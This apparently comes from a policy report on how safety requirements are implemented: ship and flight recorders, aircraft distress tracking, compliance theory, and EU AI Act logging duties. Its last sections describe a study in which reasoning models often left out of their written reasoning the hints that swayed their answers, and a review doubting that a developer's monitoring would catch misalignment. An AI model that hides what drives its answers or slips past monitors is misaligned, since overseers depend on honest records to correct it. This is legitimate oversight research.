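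A voyage data recorder must keep information "in a secure and retrievable form", according to IMO's *Recommendation on Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)*. Danelec's *Voyage Data Recorder regulations and performance standards*, a manufacturer's summary, lists what it records, including:

- the date and time, and the ship's position, speed and heading;
- conversations on the bridge and radio calls;
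- radar and electronic chart data;
- orders to the rudder and its response;
- the main alarms, and whether the watertight and fire doors are open.

The recorder stores data in two protective capsules, one fixed to the ship and one that floats free if the ship sinks, and in an internal memory. Each capsule keeps at least 48 hours of data, and the internal memory keeps at least 30 days. New data eventually replaces the old, so investigators can lose evidence if nobody saves it in time. The longer internal record makes this less likely, but only if the ship stays afloat.

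SOLAS requires an approved company to test a ship's whole voyage data recorder (VDR) system every year, including the sensors that feed it. The ship keeps the test certificate aboard, where port inspectors can read it. In *Annual testing of the VDR, S-VDR, AIS and EPIRB* (2022), the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) was still proposing a common interpretation of the testing rules.

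### The missing minute on the Dali

At 1:25 a.m. on 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali lost electrical power as it left Baltimore. About four minutes later it hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Much of the bridge collapsed, and six road workers died.

The battery in the Dali's recorder powered only the unit that recorded the bridge microphones. For the first 58 seconds of the blackout, the recorder saved no data on the ship's speed, course, heading or position, even though some navigation instruments had their own backup power and were still producing this data. The gap covers about a quarter of the time between the power failure and the collision.

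Recording resumed when the crew restored power, and it continued through a second blackout because the emergency generator was already running. The NTSB found that the generator had taken 70 seconds to start, while international rules allow 45. Even a generator that met the limit could have left a gap of up to 45 seconds in the recording.

The recorder met the international standards, which require battery power for two hours of bridge sound and none for other data. The NTSB found further problems with it:

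- It recorded only the bridge side of telephone calls, so investigators could not hear the engine room.
- It mixed several microphones into one channel, and loud alarms often covered the crew's voices.
- A technician could not download the full record on board. Investigators took the memory to the manufacturer's office in Texas, where the download took 36 hours.
- Six hours of sound came out as 2,160 separate one-minute files.

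The telephone problem was already known. After the cargo ship El Faro sank in 2015, the NTSB asked the Coast Guard to seek changes to the international standard. The Coast Guard submitted a proposal in 2019, but IMO did not require recorders to capture both sides of calls. After the Dali accident, the NTSB asked the Coast Guard to propose, among other things, that recorders keep data from any system that still has power in a blackout.

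The investigators found the cause without the missing data. Power failed twice more in April while the ship was being examined, and engineers traced the fault to a loose wire in a switchboard. The NTSB still called the recorder's data integral to its investigation, because no test could reproduce what the crew heard and said.

The recorder rule therefore got through the first three stages, and inspectors can check that a ship has a recorder and a test certificate. On the Dali, the rule partly failed at stage four. The recorder did everything the standard required, so an annual test against that standard would not have exposed the failure.

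### Flight recorders

Airliners carry two crash-resistant recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, sets the requirements for them as standards under the 1944 Chicago Convention. The convention lets a government opt out of a standard by notifying ICAO, without leaving the treaty.

Governments and airlines have implemented the recorder requirement very widely, but aircraft recorders have the same two weaknesses as ship recorders. One is that they record over old data. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it in time after the landing, so it recorded over the sound of the accident. International standards now require cockpit recorders on new large airliners to keep 25 hours of sound.

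The other weakness is loss of power. In December 2024 a Jeju Air Boeing 737 crashed at Muan in South Korea, killing 179 people. Both recorders had stopped about four minutes earlier.

Investigators also have to find the recorders. On 8 March 2014 Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people aboard. Searchers had still not found the wreck when ICAO's new tracking rules took effect in November 2016.

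### Tracking aircraft in distress

According to Avionics, ICAO's response to MH370 consisted of routine tracking, automatic tracking in an emergency, and a way to locate the wreck and recover the flight data.

Routine tracking was easy to introduce. Since November 2018 airliners have had to report their position at least every 15 minutes, and most already had satellite equipment that could do so, according to Aviation Week's *ICAO Postpones Distress Tracking Mandate*. An airliner flying at 900 km/h covers 225 km between reports, which leaves a large area to search.

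The emergency rule requires a position at least once a minute, which at the same speed means every 15 km. The aircraft must detect that it is in distress, for example from a steep dive or the loss of all its engines, and start transmitting without any action by the crew. The system must also keep working if the aircraft loses electrical power. The rule applies to new aeroplanes with a maximum take-off weight above 27 tonnes. Manufacturers were not ready on any of the dates ICAO chose.

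| Version of the rule | Aircraft that need the system | Deadline for fitting it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | New from January 2021 | On entering service |
| 2019 | New from January 2023 | On entering service |
| After the pandemic | New from January 2024 | 1 January 2025 |
| EU exemptions | New from January 2024 | 30 June 2026, or 31 December 2026 for two types |

ICAO's *Status of Contracting States' Implementation of Standards* (2024) records that the first delay followed a survey of the industry's readiness. Avionics' *Keeping Track of GADSS* reports that Perry Flint of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, said in 2019 that the industry should be ready by 2023. It also reports that no government had yet written the emergency rule into its own law. The pandemic then caused a second delay. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed moving the European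 dates to match, and no government or company objected.

Even the 2025 deadline was too early for some aircraft. IATA's *ICAO Global Aeronautical Distress & Safety System (GADSS)* estimated that the number of aircraft without the required equipment could peak at about 750 that year. Governments granted temporary exemptions, and Transport Malta (2025) lists several that run into spring 2026. African Pilot (2025) reported that by September 2025 one manufacturer's equipment was certified for the Boeing 737 and 787 but still awaiting certification for the 767 and 777.

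IATA's *Implementation of New Mandates in Aircraft Operation* (2025) complained that ICAO had set dates without properly analysing technology and supply chains. Airlines had to answer for missing equipment that only manufacturers could provide. IATA has an obvious interest in later deadlines, but its argument fits the record. IATA says it takes at least five to ten years to design and certify an airliner. The original rule allowed just over four years for a new system on existing designs. The short deadline alone cannot explain why some aircraft types still lacked the system almost ten years later.

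The United States does not require the system. It notified ICAO that it would instead track aircraft by radar and by the position signals that aircraft broadcast. Satellites can pick up these signals every few seconds over the ocean, far more often than the rule requires. IATA considers satellite tracking a robust substitute until airlines have the new equipment. But the signals come from the aircraft's transponder, which stops working if a pilot switches it off or its power fails. MH370's transponder stopped about 40 minutes into the flight.

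By December 2024, about 88 countries had told ICAO that they were meeting the requirement, according to *Global Aeronautical Distress Safety System (GADSS)*, a notice from the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The notice advised American operators to check the rules of the countries they fly to. Those countries can restrict aircraft without the system, which gives them some leverage, as ports have over tankers, but many were issuing exemptions.

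The European exemptions have now mostly ended. According to Transport Malta's *Autonomous Distress Tracking (ADT)* (2026), every type was expected to comply from July 2026 except the freighter version of the Boeing 777 and the Gulfstream G650 business jet, whose exemptions may last until 31 December 2026. More of the receiving system is also in place. In November 2025 a French rescue coordination centre began feeding the signals into a worldwide database shared by airlines and rescue services, and five other centres are due to follow (ICAO's *Global aircraft emergency signals now reach rescue services directly*).

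The emergency rule stayed at stage two for about eight years until its deadline, and has since largely reached stage three in Europe. It stopped at stage one in the United States, where the government opted out. The equipment has little record at stage four because few new aircraft get into distress. The maker's several thousand successful flight hours show that the device runs without trouble, but not how well it detects an emergency.

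The rule does not apply to aircraft built before 2024, so an aircraft as old as the one that flew as MH370 would not need the system today. Airliners typically fly for 25 to 30 years, so most of the world's fleet will remain exempt for a long time, and some aircraft could still be in service without the system around 2050.

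## What separates the rules that were carried out from those that were not

Oil tankers have the ballast tanks that MARPOL requires, but the Pentagon cancelled its 1% limit on dud bomblets thirteen months before it was due to apply. Scholars of international law and politics have long disagreed about why governments keep some promises and not others. They have mostly studied treaties on trade, arms control and pollution, so safeguards on weapons, ships, satellites and aircraft are a useful test of their explanations.

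The table shows how far each requirement got toward implementation. The Norwegian and American limits were national policies, not treaty rules, but they raised the same engineering problems.

| Requirement | Type of rule | Who pays | Deferral | Who can check | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mines that go dead when adrift | Performance | Navies | Open-ended | Only someone who takes a mine apart | Not binding in either World War |
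| Landmines that a detector can find | Mainly equipment | Armies | Up to 9 years | Anyone who has the mine and a detector | Apparently in new mines; old stock uncertain |
| Scattered mines that destroy themselves | Performance | Armies | Up to 9 years | Deminers, if they know how many landed and when | In American mines; the Soviet-designed PFM-1S seems to lack the backup |
| Norway's 1% limit on M85 duds | Performance | Army | None | Army testers | Just missed on the test range; Israeli M85s did far worse in Lebanon |
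| American 1% limit on bomblet duds | Performance | Armed services | 10 years | Only the Pentagon | Cancelled before the deadline |
| Design conditions in the Convention on Cluster Munitions | Equipment | Armies | None for use | Anyone who opens a shell | Members have destroyed their declared stocks |
| Separate ballast tanks | Equipment | Shipowners | Mainly for older ships | Surveyors, insurers and ports | All five stages |
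| Oily-water separators | Equipment, with a performance limit | Shipowners | Extra time for older ships | Ports can see the separator, but rarely whether crews use it | On board, but some crews bypass it |
| Satellite off commands | Equipment that must "ensure" a result | Operators | None | The licensing government, before launch | Possibly missing on some satellites; failed on Galaxy 15 |
| Ship voyage data recorders | Equipment | Shipowners | Phased in from 2002 | Ports, from a yearly test certificate | On board; partly failed on the Dali |
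| Distress tracking on new aircraft | Performance | Manufacturers and airlines | Several postponements | Aviation regulators | Largely installed in Europe; the United States opted out |

The ship rules generally got further than the weapons rules, and a good theory should explain why.

### Vague rules, weak capacity and too little time

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally try to keep their treaties. They reason that governments cannot recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty each day, that officials tend to follow established rules, and that each state had a chance to protect its interests before it consented. They accept that nobody can prove this assumption.

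In their view, states that fall short rarely do so deliberately. The usual causes are unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, and the time that large changes take. They liken these causes to legal defences because other members often accept them as excuses.

Unclear wording could explain the failure of the sea mine convention, which told navies to convert old mines "as soon as possible". But the American 1% limit was clear and still failed, while the rule on detectable landmines did better although it specified neither a detector nor a depth. Chayes and Chayes warn that precision creates loopholes. The landmine annex is an example, because its exact failure rates apply only to a mine's design and construction.

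Chayes and Chayes also describe the Reagan administration's efforts in the 1980s to test parts of a space-based missile defence, although a treaty with the Soviet Union restricted such tests. A special legal unit in the Pentagon checked that each test item was too weak to count as a banned component. The unit's rules were secret, and outsiders could not necessarily see what made an item too weak. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. Outsiders also cannot check the Pentagon's claim about the shells it sent to Ukraine, because the test data behind it are secret.

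Governments found it harder to change their own mines than to change privately owned tankers, although capacity should matter least when a treaty covers only what governments do themselves. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, whereas controlling pollution means regulating thousands of companies.

Chayes and Chayes allow one exception, that even a state's own weapons can be a problem if the treaty requires something costly, such as dismantling them. Refitting old mines is one such requirement. Yet the United States, with the world's largest defence budget, could not replace its bomblets in ten years, while Pakistan reported meeting the deadline for detectable mines. Pakistan's task was much easier, so engineering difficulty explains the difference better than state resources do.

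Statistical studies of air pollution treaties also cast doubt on the capacity explanation. *Does capacity increase compliance?* (2020) covers 31 states over three decades and finds that more capable states complied less. It suggests that capable governments are also better at pursuing goals that conflict with the treaty. Norway, for example, missed a target for nitrogen oxides while helping its oil industry expand. *Can the management school explain noncompliance with international environmental agreements?* (2018) examines a single one of these treaties and finds that its wording was clear and that political capacity did not improve compliance. Cutting a country's emissions is very different from fitting a device, but the Pentagon also had skilled engineers and spent the money on other things.

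Lack of time best explains the delays in aircraft distress tracking, where the first deadline allowed just over four years. It is a poor explanation for the American bomblets, because the Army began developing new shells only in the last year before the limit was due to apply. A longer deferral might just have postponed the start.

Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, much as American police tolerate drivers who commonly exceed the speed limit by about ten miles an hour. Chayes and Chayes treat a missing report as a minor lapse unless the treaty depends on it. In 2025, 41 of the 107 members of the amended mines protocol did not report. That is hard to dismiss as minor, because the reports are almost the only official information about old stocks.

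### Promises that change little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties, but think this shows little because states choose which treaties to make, and most of those treaties ask for only small changes. They give the example of a school board member whose district has cut most orchestra rehearsals. Its orchestras make no more mistakes than those in a rival district that kept its music funding, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may be playing easier music.

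A treaty is deep if it requires a state to depart a long way from what it would have done without one. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating, and the stronger the punishment needs to be to deter it. In one mathematical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. If they agree to a 5% cut, each can keep the other in compliance by threatening to abandon the deal for two periods. The deepest cut that any such threat can sustain is about 37%, and that requires a punishment that never ends.

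The United States easily accepted the limits on self-destructing mines because its mines had used the same basic design since 1970, so the rule required almost no change. The mooring switch in British sea mines is similar, because it also protected the ship that laid the mines.

Ballast tanks required a much bigger change, and the penalty for not complying was substantial. Downs and colleagues point out that a port could detain a tanker without the right certificate, and that detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day in lost earnings. They use the tanker case to argue against scholars who think enforcement matters little.

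Breaking a weapons rule is much harder to punish than breaking a trade rule. A country can answer a broken trade promise by raising its own tariffs. If it answers undetectable mines by laying some of its own, most of the harm falls on farmers and deminers, not on the government that broke the rule. The 1907 convention had a crude form of reciprocity, since it applied only if every country in the war had joined, but this meant that one non-member released all the others from the rules.

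States have also deliberately broken limits on military hardware. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s allowed aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to reach 33,000 tons. Two American conversions were closer to 36,000, and Japan's cruiser Atago was 20% heavier than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and did little about those it knew of. Downs and colleagues reasonably conclude that neither vague wording nor a lack of capacity can explain such cheating.

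The cluster munitions convention is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. Its members have destroyed 179 million submunitions, though nobody threatened to punish them if they did not. Some members may have been willing to give up the weapons anyway, and Norway already had a moratorium, but Britain had fired more than 100,000 M85 submunitions in Iraq in 2003 before it joined. Downs and colleagues accept that changes in ideas, technology and prices can make states cooperate more without enforcement. Such changes can also make states cooperate less, and Lithuania has since left the convention.

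A treaty may be able to demand more if it admits only states that are likely to comply. In the cluster munitions negotiations, for example, a group of states led by Norway agreed on a strict treaty without the United States, Russia or China, while the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes all three, could not agree on a weaker one.

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reviewed 224 quantitative studies and found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. For other treaties, including those on shipping and security, enforcement such as financial sanctions or expulsion was the only design choice that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This supports Downs's side of the argument, but an average over whole treaties can hide a single successful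 rule, such as the one on ballast tanks. Oran Young and co-authors combined two large research projects and found that environmental agreements clearly make a difference.

### Compliance is not the same as effect

Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguishes compliance, where behaviour matches a rule, from effectiveness, where the rule changes behaviour in the way its makers wanted.

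States can comply with a rule that has little effect. For many years the whaling treaties set quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so whalers complied and the rule changed almost nothing. Even that record of compliance was partly false, because the Soviet Union reported fewer whales than it caught. According to *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, the collapse of the Soviet economy had already brought Russia's emissions far below its baseline under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty.

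The American ozone limit probably improved air quality in Los Angeles, even without the city fully complying. Los Angeles exceeded the limit on as many as 180 days a year in the late 1980s and on fewer than 60 in 1999.

The American limit on bomblet duds may have had a similar effect, even though no commander ever had to obey it. Six months after the Pentagon announced the limit, the Army stopped buying guided rockets that carried bomblets. By contrast, the limits on self-destructing mines probably changed little about American mines, which already met them on paper.

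To measure a rule's effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. They can sometimes learn this from a natural experiment. When Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of drivers going faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first months. Researchers have no such comparison for the sea mine and satellite rules.

Some scholars want to stop studying compliance for this reason. Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, reports that the political scientist Lisa Martin considers compliance the wrong measure for finding out what law causes. Putnam (2019) replies that abandoning the study of compliance would make it harder to see how law affects behaviour. Compliance with a safety requirement is worth recording even if the law did not cause it, because a farmer benefits when a mine contains enough metal to be detected,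 whatever the reason the metal is there.

### Who pays, who loses and who can refuse

The cases suggest four other explanations. One is that the people who pay for a safeguard are often not the people it protects. Raustiala describes a school of thought that explains compliance partly by who gains and who loses within each country. An army pays for a better fuze, but most of the benefit goes to civilians in another country, who have no vote or influence in the army's own. Armies had more reason to add metal to their mines, because their own soldiers have to clear them. But shipowners installed ballast tanks even though they paid $5 million for them and the tanks mostly benefited other people's beaches. A mismatch between costs and benefits makes a rule harder to carry out, but not impossible.

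A safeguard can also take away an advantage. For this reason, Germany opposed the one-hour limit on drifting mines, and some CCW members refused to make anti-vehicle mines detectable. Ballast tanks were a commercial disadvantage too, since they take up cargo space, but a shipowner's competitors had to have the same tanks. An army cannot be sure that its enemy will follow the same rule. This explanation does not fit anti-personnel mines, though. Metal also makes those easier for an enemy to find, yet the United States, China and Russia all accepted the rule that they must be detectable.

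The strongest contrast in the table is between visible features and results that have to be measured. An inspector can find a ballast tank in one visit, but measuring a bomblet's failure rate takes hundreds of trials, and the result may not hold on other ground. Treaties also differ in who gathers the information, as Xinyuan Dai points out. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, an international agency does its own inspections, while the mines protocol relies on governments' own reports.

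Visibility does not predict every result, however. Separators are easy to see, but some crews bypass them. Distress tracking is a performance rule, yet manufacturers have largely met it in Europe because regulators examine the equipment before an aircraft enters service. An unobservable result is less of a problem if someone tests the device beforehand and can reject it.

That points to the last explanation, which is that someone other than the owner and its government can refuse the equipment. A tanker needs a surveyor, an insurer and a port, and an airliner needs a regulator's approval in each country it serves. An army usually needs nobody's permission to use its own mines. Raustiala notes that ports rarely detained tankers. Shipbuilders and classification societies did much of the enforcing because they used the treaty's rules as their standard, although no treaty obliged them to. Once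 a yard had built the tanks into the hull, the owner could not take them out.

This explanation also has exceptions. Governments license satellites and can refuse them, yet the ITU still worried that some lacked an off command. Many tankers that carry oil in breach of sanctions keep sailing after losing access to mainstream insurance. Third parties can also enforce only the existing standards, and the Dali's recorder met them.

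### Why these cases cannot settle the matter

The table has eleven rows, fewer than the 16 combinations of yes and no that the four explanations drawn from the cases allow. For most of the weapons rules, the army pays for the safeguard and may lose an advantage by adopting it, civilians benefit, and no outsider can refuse the weapon. Most of the ship rules involve third parties and visible equipment. If the ship rules are carried out more often, the cases alone cannot show which difference is responsible. Some rows also come from the same treaty, so they are not independent.

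The choice of cases also skews the evidence toward failures. Researchers investigated Galaxy 15 and the Dali because something had gone wrong, and they had no reason to write about the many off commands and recorders that worked. Counts of duds come from places where people had already found them. Weapons that governments keep secret may be better or worse than outsiders know.

Comparisons within one treaty are more reliable because fewer other things differ. The same certificate covers ballast tanks and separators, the same surveyors and ports check them, and shipowners pay for both, but crews can bypass only the separators. This is fairly good evidence that a safeguard is less likely to be carried out when it depends on the people it inconveniences.

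### What to look for in a new requirement

The power of outsiders to refuse a device has the most support, because the tanker case and the review of 224 studies both suggest that enforcement matters. Nobody has tried it on an army's own weapons, however. With that caution, a new requirement has better prospects if:

- a port, insurer, regulator or customer can refuse the device and loses little by doing so;
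- an inspector can confirm the feature on the device itself in one visit;
- the safeguard is built into the structure and works without anyone switching it on;
- competitors have to install it at the same time;
- owners have their own reasons to want it;
- a working version exists before the law sets a deadline.

It has worse prospects if:

- it sets a failure rate, and only the user of the device has the test results;
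- the safeguard matters only in rare emergencies, so faults can stay hidden for years;
- old devices stay in service for decades, and owners can convert them at their own pace;
- the government that made the promise is the only buyer, user and judge of the device;
- the safeguard gives up an advantage that a rival may keep;
- a single official can cancel the deadline.

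## Logging requirements for AI systems

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires some AI systems to keep an event log. Like the recorder rules for ships and aircraft, this requirement gives investigators a record made before anyone knew something would go wrong.

### What a log contains

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications. For each applicant, the software records the time, the model version, the applicant's data, the score and any error message in a log file. If refusals double in March, the bank's engineers can check whether the increase began with a new model version or a different mix of applicants.

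*Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's technical guide to the EU AI Act, recommends giving every training dataset its own identifier so that engineers can trace a bad output back to the data behind it. An inference log, which records a model's inputs and outputs, helps them notice drift, a gradual change in the incoming data that can make the model less accurate.

An AI agent needs a longer log because it carries out a task in several steps. It may search the web, edit a file and send an email, and each of these "tool calls" can have its own entry. Current logs typically record inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML.

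### What the AI Act requires

The duty applies to two groups of high-risk systems. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. The second is AI that is a safety component in products, such as medical devices and lifts, that need an outside safety assessment under the laws in Annex I. Most chatbots and coding assistants are in neither group.

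Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or in which someone has substantially modified it;
- helping the provider, the company that develops the system, to monitor it after sale;
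- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to monitor its operation.

Article 12 is a loose equipment rule because it lists the purposes of logging and leaves the provider to work out which events to record. It specifies what to log for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result.

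Companies can easily misread this. *Record-Keeping*, a set of unfinished compliance notes from the German firm Bauer Group, treats nearly the same four items as the minimum for every high-risk system. If a company followed that list for a credit-scoring system, its log might leave out the score.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, and each party has to keep only the logs under its control. If a bank that uses the system runs it on its own servers, the bank holds the logs, and if the provider hosts the system, the provider usually does.

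The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for some of the harms the Act is meant to prevent. A job applicant who learns eight months after a rejection that an AI system ranked her may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the entry. Ships, by comparison, must keep their oil record books for three years. But an AI log may hold sensitive details about thousands of people, so keeping it longer puts their privacy at risk.

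Authorities can demand a provider's logs if they give reasons. Breaches of the main duties for high-risk systems carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though for smaller firms the limit is the lower of the two.

### The postponement

The high-risk duties, which also include the Act's stop function, were due to apply to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published the regulation on 24 July and that it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

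The regulation's preamble gives two reasons for postponing the rules. The European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that tell firms how to comply, and many governments were late in appointing the authorities and setting up the assessment systems that would apply the rules. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date would raise firms' costs and might prevent the rules from being applied effectively.

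The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the duties until it decided that the standards were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as a final limit. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier to enforce, because a start that depends on somebody declaring the preparations complete resembles the 1907 promise to convert sea mines "as soon as possible".

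More than a hundred civil society organisations opposed the wider package of changes to EU digital law, which they saw as a rollback of people's rights. The EU's data protection authorities were more measured in their joint opinion of January 2026. They worried about the effect on fundamental rights while AI was changing so quickly, and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

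The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* objects to describing the Act as "delayed" by the EU, noting that the amendment cancelled nothing already in force and added two prohibitions. These took effect on 2 December 2026 and cover AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

The argument that missing standards prevent compliance is weaker for logging than for most of the other duties, because firms already log their software and can comply with Article 12 without a standard. But without one, they can't be certain that their logs comply. A firm that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that European standards bodies wrote and the EU has officially listed, is presumed to comply, while a firm that designs its own log has to convince an authority that it chose the right events to record.

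The grace period for existing systems may matter more than the new dates. A system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. The amendment applies this to a whole type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the date can go on selling identical units without any new obligations.

The AI Act's grace period benefits a provider that gets just one unit onto the market in November 2027. MARPOL's order-date rule stopped tanker owners from exploiting a similar gap. The Act's grace period ends in August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities but has no end date for other systems, whereas the landmine protocol's deferral ended for every state after nine years.

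Software changes far more often than a ship's hull, so many systems will lose the exemption within a few years. But the provider is the first to judge whether an update is significant, and has a reason to decide that it isn't.

### The unfinished standard

Two documents are supposed to tell firms how to build a log. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes the general capabilities a logging system needs and a common structure for log entries. The European one, prEN 18229-1, connects those capabilities to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment.

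The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), warns that it is not a European Standard and may change without notice. It also relies on three other documents that were unfinished when it came out, including the international logging standard. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists that standard as a final draft. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for its European version. If that date holds, firms will have less than six months to use it before the duties begin. The EU must also officially list the European standard before anyone can rely on the presumption of compliance.

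The European draft has separate logging requirements for events that could lead to harm, signs that someone has substantially modified the system, and what the provider and deployer need for their monitoring. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as sensor values or performance, from changes outside it, such as new users or surroundings. But firms identify which events to log through their own risk management, so a provider that overlooks a danger will probably not log the events that would reveal it.

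The amendment removed AI in machines from the Act's main high-risk rules and required the Commission to add equivalent requirements, including one on keeping logs, to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

### Recorders in cars that drive themselves

UN Regulation No. 157 sets a much more precise logging requirement. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on a motorway while the driver does not have to watch the road. Governments adopted it in 2020 under a 1958 treaty on vehicle standards. A country that applies a regulation under this treaty accepts approvals from other participating countries. The EU, Japan and Britain take part in the treaty, but the United States does not.

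The regulation requires a data storage system for automated driving. It records:

- when the system switches on and off, and how;
- when the system asks the driver to take over;
- when the system ignores or reduces the driver's steering or braking;
- emergency manoeuvres, and the slow stop that the car makes if the driver does not respond;
- detected collisions and severe failures.

Each entry has a date, a time and the reason for the event. The data must survive a crash of a specified severity, and investigators must be able to retrieve them even if the car has lost main power. The recorder on the ship Dali kept power for only part of its data. The manufacturer must also protect the record against tampering.

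The entries show only whether the human or the system was driving at a given moment, which courts and insurers need to know after a crash. The regulation could list the events to log because it covers a single function. Article 12 has to cover hiring software, medical devices and border checks, so a single list for all of them would have been hard to write. The draft standard could have listed events for each type of use, but it has done so only for biometric identification.

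An approval authority must examine the car before the manufacturer can sell it, and can refuse approval if the recorder is missing. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under the regulation in December 2021. Few cars with such systems have reached the road since, so little public evidence exists of how the recorders perform in real crashes.

UN negotiators have also drafted a regulation for automated driving systems in general, including driverless cars, and scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. The draft keeps the recorder and would also require manufacturers to show how they manage safety, present a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, and report on its performance after sale. These additions address a weakness of the recorder, which can show that a car braked too late but not why.

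### What the log leaves out

A complete log of an AI system's inputs and outputs would still omit most of the computation between them. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and performs billions of calculations for each one. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each passing on 10,000 two-byte numbers per token. Storing those numbers would take 2 megabytes per token (100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes), so a 1,000-token answer would need 2 gigabytes, compared with about 4 kilobytes for its text. Even with those numbers, researchers can explain only part of what a model computes.

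A cheaper approach is to record the input, the exact model version and the settings so that engineers can rerun the calculation. This works only if the provider still has that version, which Article 12 does not expressly require it to keep. The rerun can also give slightly different results because large computer systems don't always do arithmetic in the same order.

Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and a log can include it, but this reasoning may leave out what produced the answer. Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so complete reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it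 in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are from early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about newer ones, but an investigator still cannot assume that logged reasoning is complete. Some companies also show their customers only a summary of the reasoning, in which case a deployer can log only the summary.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures happen because it was unclear who was responsible for a decision, or because human oversight broke down. A log may show that a loan officer clicked "approve" four seconds after the score appeared, but not whether she read the file. The paper proposes a minimum record of how people and the system work together. This would help investigators, but it would also record employees in more detail, which they may reasonably object to.

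### Who reads the record

Keeping a log does little good unless someone looks at it. The best-documented example of such review comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. An appendix to its *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models, mostly with automated checks run after the event, and the limitations of that monitoring. Article 12 does not require any of this, because a company's internal use of a general model is not normally a high-risk use.

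The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as low. In February the company had called it very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It thought the rating was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and it gave much less credit to the safeguards or the models' training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

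The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contains examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples gave them a lower opinion of the monitoring than the public version alone would have. A company can have good reasons to withhold such examples, since describing what a monitor misses also helps people who want to evade it. But withholding them still leaves outsiders with a more favorable view of the safeguard than better-informed readers have.

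Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied on Anthropic's report and did not examine the logs. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

Two other METR reviews show how much outside scrutiny depends on access to evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". The mistake was small, but a reader with only the summary would probably not have noticed it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR much more access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, so readers at least know that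 evidence is missing.

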